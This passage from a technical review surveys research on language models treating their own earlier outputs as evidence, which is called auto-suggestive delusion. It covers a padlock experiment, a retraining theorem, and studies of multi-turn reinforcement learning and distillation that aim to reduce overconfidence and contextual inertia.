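Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the lock opens when all of them match a secret code. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the other five were random. The experts knew the whole code, so they opened the lock by flipping only the switches that didn't match it.

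A small transformer learned from these games and then played without the code. It could learn the ten fixed digits, but it had to guess the other five. The researchers labeled its games as successes or failures and trained it further on these labeled games. They measured delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability that the lock would open and the true probability.

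| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | – | 0.05% |

A model that is certain of success when the true chance is 25% scores 1.386, while one that puts the chance at 53% scores 0.177. The extra training therefore removed most of the delusion, but a noticeable error could remain.

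The model's play hardly improved. A player who flips each of the five uncertain switches at most once passes through at most six of their 32 possible settings, so it can open at most 19% of the locks. Doing much better would require flipping some switches again after a failure, which Douglas and colleagues say a good player without the code might have to do. The model had learned that its first attempt often fails, but apparently not much about what to do next.

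### The retraining theorem

Douglas and colleagues also prove a theorem about retraining, but it concerns predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model expects its future moves to be worse than they will be. The theorem describes a model that repeatedly plays, keeps its winning games and learns to imitate them. In a game with a single move, after k rounds of this,

π<sub>k</sub>(a) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(a) × P(win | a)<sup>k</sup>,

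where π<sub>0</sub>(a) is the original probability of the action a. Actions with a lower chance of winning fade away. In longer games, the last moves improve first, which raises the value of the earlier moves that lead to them.

In the three-card game, three diamonds always win and an opening heart wins half the time. After one round of retraining on the random players' wins, the model's probability of starting with a diamond falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But the model now always follows a first diamond with two more, so the probability rises to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 over the next three rounds.

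The theorem assumes a game with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of moves, and a win or loss at the end. It also assumes that the original policy gives every action a nonzero probability and that each round of retraining is exact. The policy sees the full state of the game, which rules out the hidden facts that cause auto-suggestive delusions. For those delusions, Douglas and colleagues give only the shorter argument about independence between a and θ. They work it out for a game with one hidden observation and extend it informally to longer games.

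The two results also require different data. The theorem requires keeping only the wins, but in the game with the prize and the frog, doing so restores the delusion. A developer who wants to remove both errors has to keep the failures and label them as such, as the researchers did with the padlock.

Even then, telling the model that it will succeed can bring the delusion back. If someone who doesn't know where the prize is tells the model that the game ends in a win, and the model then opens box 1, it will infer that the prize is in box 1. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the goal is an action, so the model shouldn't treat it as evidence about the hidden fact.

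To test the theorem, Douglas and colleagues trained another small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They told it that it would win and had it play against random opponents. Then they trained it on 10,000 of its own games and repeated the cycle. The table shows averages over four runs, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| | Score when moving first | Score when moving second | Incoherence when moving first | Incoherence when moving second |
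|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model played better, but its incoherence fell and then rose again. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit, but it means better scores are weak evidence of more coherent predictions. Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work.

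### What the reward depends on

Developers usually train language models on their own outputs with reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely if a program or another model scores them highly. The user's messages and the output of software tools are part of the context, but developers usually don't train the model to predict them. In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) state that only the tokens that the model generated should update its parameters.

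In reinforcement learning, any correction has to come through the reward, whereas in the padlock experiment the model learned to predict whether its own actions would open the lock.

In the fast-food example, training on the model's own outputs can remove the error if the real menu determines the reward. The model samples "cheeseburgers" and the customer says it's tacos. With the numbers used earlier, conditioning gives cheeseburgers a probability of 83%, while intervening gives 20%. With that reward, repeating "cheeseburgers" earns 0.2 on average and switching to "tacos" earns 0.8, so reinforcement learning will favor switching even if the model never computes a probability for θ.

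A judge who hasn't seen the menu could have the opposite effect by preferring replies that agree with what the assistant said before. If the customer hasn't objected, either dish is right half the time, so rewarding correct answers doesn't train the model to doubt its first answer. To correct the model's confidence, the reward would have to depend on the probability it states, for example by penalizing the squared error of that probability.

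Rewarding consistency can be appropriate for personas. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a patient, a student and a chat partner. They rewarded lines that agreed with the assigned description and with each other, and reduced inconsistency by over 55%. The assigned description is a sound standard because the developer has fixed it. But rewarding a model for agreeing with its own lines would also favor repeating an earlier false claim, such as one about a menu.

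Many methods also include a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this training. With a penalty of strength β on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy is

π(b | h) ∝ π<sub>old</sub>(b | h) × exp(r(b) / β),

where r(b) is the average reward for the reply b. Suppose that the old model gives the odds of 19 to 4 for cheeseburgers from the example above. With β = 0.1, the trained model says "tacos" 99% of the time. With β = 1, it does so only 28% of the time, although it knows from the rewards that "tacos" is usually right. A strong penalty can therefore preserve much of the delusion's effect on behavior.

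### Training on single replies

In single-turn training, the model receives a complete question, writes one reply and gets a reward. It has to continue from its own reasoning within the reply, which exposes it to some of its own mistakes. This may partly explain why thinking models resisted self-conditioning on the running-sum task. But single-turn training doesn't cover what happens after a user reacts to the model's answer.

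Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* that models often repeated their answers more after single-turn training. The share of unique answers a model gave when told to try again fell from 78% to 66% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 38% to 15% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A model they trained themselves gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on about 70% of the problems it failed.

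A model could repeat its answer because it takes its first answer to be true, or because its answers vary less. A model that ignored the earlier turns and gave one answer 93% of the time would give it five times in a row in 70% of cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the repetition to the low entropy that single-turn training produces.

They then trained a model over several turns, with "try again" as the only feedback after a wrong answer. Success within five turns was up to 14% higher than with single-turn training. They also tested rewards that shrank with each extra turn and penalized repeated answers.

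In this training, a conversation ends as soon as the answer is right, so every earlier answer in the context is wrong. The model can do well by learning never to repeat an earlier answer, without judging whether that answer was plausible. It might then give a wrong answer when a user asks it to double-check a correct one.

Liu, Song and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about training over several turns. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school math and told it to reconsider after each wrong answer. The three training schemes they compared differed in which of the model's replies updated its parameters and in whether a correct answer earned a smaller reward after more attempts. Models trained this way did no better over eight turns than models trained on a single turn, and generally did worse when the eight attempts were independent.

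However, the researchers tested at a temperature of zero, where eight independent attempts normally give the same answer, so that measure amounts to accuracy on the first attempt. The single-turn model scored about the same on both measures, so it gained almost nothing from seven further chances. This fits the repetition that Liu, Wang and colleagues found. Models trained over several turns started lower and caught up by revising their answers.

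Another problem with single-turn training is that its questions are nearly always complete. In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found that this training made models more likely to answer questions that lacked necessary information. They therefore removed conditions from some training questions and rewarded the model for asking about the missing conditions, hedging or declining to answer.

| Accuracy on math problems revealed over several turns | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
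|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.0% | 35.4% |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| With rewards for asking or hedging | 32.8% | 55.4% |

Wang, Mu and colleagues say that single-turn training impairs conversation, but they acknowledge that it raised accuracy in both models, probably because the models became better at math. They also describe their method as about 75% better than single-turn training, but that figure matches its average gain over the original models. Its gains over single-turn training were 26% and 17%.

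Their method mainly keeps guesses out of the context. If a model requests the missing price instead of inventing one, it has no invented price to rely on later. This is useful, but it doesn't teach the model how to treat a guess it has already made.

### Training on whole conversations

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on what to do after a misleading reply. They looked at conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though the model usually solved the problem when given all the information at once. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of these failures to the model's earlier replies. It also judged that final answers stuck to the previous reply about equally closely whether the history had led to a wrong answer or a right one.

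They trained the model on conversations in which it did worse than when given the full problem in one message. The model wrote new final replies, and each received a reward for being correct plus a smaller one for resembling what the original model would have written from the full problem. The smaller reward was the geometric mean of the probabilities the original model assigned to each token of the reply when given only the user's information.

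The tests used conversations in which the user either gave the details of a math problem gradually or started with wrong details and then corrected them.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, gradual details | Qwen2.5-7B, corrections | Llama 3.2 3B, gradual details | Llama 3.2 3B, corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 66.9% | 47.0% | 58.5% |
| Imitating correct replies | 74.0% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 51.9% |
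| Preferring correct replies to wrong ones | 63.3% | 52.2% | 55.9% | 36.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, correctness only | 80.3% | 83.6% | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with both rewards | 85.7% | 82.2% | 64.9% | 64.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved results in every column, while training on prepared replies sometimes made the models worse at handling corrections. After training with both rewards, final answers followed the previous reply less closely in the histories that had led to wrong answers, but still followed it closely in the good histories. This is the most direct evidence that such training can change how a model uses its own text. Better arithmetic can't explain all of the improvement, because Qwen's accuracy when details were given gradually also rose from 73% to 100% of its accuracy on complete problems.

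The reward for resemblance compares each new reply with one the original model writes without seeing the earlier replies, so it works much like deleting them. It should have the same weakness with messages such as "No, the other one", which the original model can't interpret without the earlier reply.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used a similar comparison in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first taught each model to wait or ask when details were missing. The model then held conversations, sampling its own intermediate replies. At the end, they trained its next-word probabilities to match those of its original version, which received all the user's details in one message.

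On math problems, this closed 75% to 100% of the gap between accuracy over several turns and accuracy with all the details at once. Llama 3.1 8B also allows a comparison between training on its own replies and training on prepared ones:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy over several turns |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| Learning to wait or ask | 55.6% |
| Then matching, with prepared intermediate replies | 60.0% |
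| Then matching, with its own intermediate replies | 71.7% |

With all the details in one message, the original model scored 71.5%. The 11.7-point advantage from training on the model's own replies is strong evidence for on-policy training. But by this stage, most of those replies were requests for information, not guesses. The model may have benefited mainly from practice with its own way of asking, which would remedy exposure bias. The initial training had also made it wait too often, and practice in its own conversations could correct that.

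The simulated users in these conversations never changed the details they gave. In a small further test, users gave false values and corrected them later, and the trained Llama model did about as well as it did with cooperative users.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches by rewarding the model both for correct answers and for waiting to answer when that was justified. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that this raised multi-turn accuracy from 55% to 76% of single-turn accuracy, averaged over four kinds of task. Their own method reached 74%, and 77% when they also told the model to hold off answering if information was missing.

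### Learning from a teacher's reactions

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model supplies the probabilities that the student should have given to each word. This resembles counterfactual teaching, except that the teacher usually reads the same history as the student. If the student has written "cheeseburgers", the teacher may also treat that word as evidence about the menu, and the student would then be trained on probabilities that contain the same delusion.

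The teacher's advice also gets less reliable as the student's mistakes add up. *TCOD* (2026) reports that in tasks with many turns, the teacher gives lower and lower probabilities to the student's words, because the student's errors lead to situations that the teacher doesn't handle well. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports the same growing mismatch, which longer training didn't relieve. *TCOD* starts training on short stretches of a task and gradually lengthens them. The other method lets the teacher take some of the turns at first and gradually hands them all to the student.

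A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. When Chen, Wu and Leskovec used Llama 3.1 8B to teach a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in the standard way, the student's accuracy over several turns fell from 39.2% to 30.7%. They note that even the strongest models lose accuracy when they receive information gradually.

Giving the teacher extra information also creates a problem, because the student learns to act as if it knew the answer. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) tested a teacher that was a copy of the student but could also see a complete successful solution. The student sometimes ended up worse than before training, because the teacher favored copying the solution over making the right decision at that turn. Replacing the full solution with short feedback on each turn reduced the problem.

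### Full or partial removal

Training on a model's own conversations may remove the error completely because it addresses the cause. The model's guesses are independent of the facts it can't see, so a reward that depends on those facts favors correct use of the history. The model can use the assistant's label to recognize when this applies. In the experiments, some models recovered all the accuracy they had lost over several turns, and one relied less on misleading replies while still using the useful ones.

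In all these experiments, however, the user has supplied every fact needed to solve the problem by the end of the conversation, so θ is no longer hidden. A model can succeed by learning to prefer the user's details to its own guesses. It could still grow more confident in a guess that nobody checks, and the causal argument predicts the clearest delusion in that case.

Training can also teach a model to misinterpret users' silence. Suppose that simulated customers object to every wrong answer and never to a right one. The model learns that silence after "cheeseburgers" means that cheeseburgers are on the menu. If real customers let half of all wrong answers pass, and the two dishes were equally likely at first, the probability that cheeseburgers are on the menu is only 67%, so the model would again be too sure of its own guess.

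Post-training hasn't removed the wider problem from current systems. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 still showed context pollution, and they suggest reinforcement learning over several turns as a future remedy. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models still did worse when a question arrived in pieces, even when they could look up documents. The best search method lost the most accuracy in absolute terms. Some of the loss came from the searches, since forming the query differently for one keyword method cut its average loss from 6.5 to 3.6 points on a standard score.

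None of these studies measured a model's belief about a hidden fact before and after training. Researchers could do this with the OLMo-3 checkpoints that Asvin G. and Lindsey used to study recognition. They could give each checkpoint the latitude test with blank advice, in which Gemma became overconfident when it saw its own earlier choice. If reinforcement learning removes the delusion, this overconfidence should shrink at that stage. If the model has only learned to give more weight to what users tell it, the overconfidence should remain, because the advice in this test is blank.
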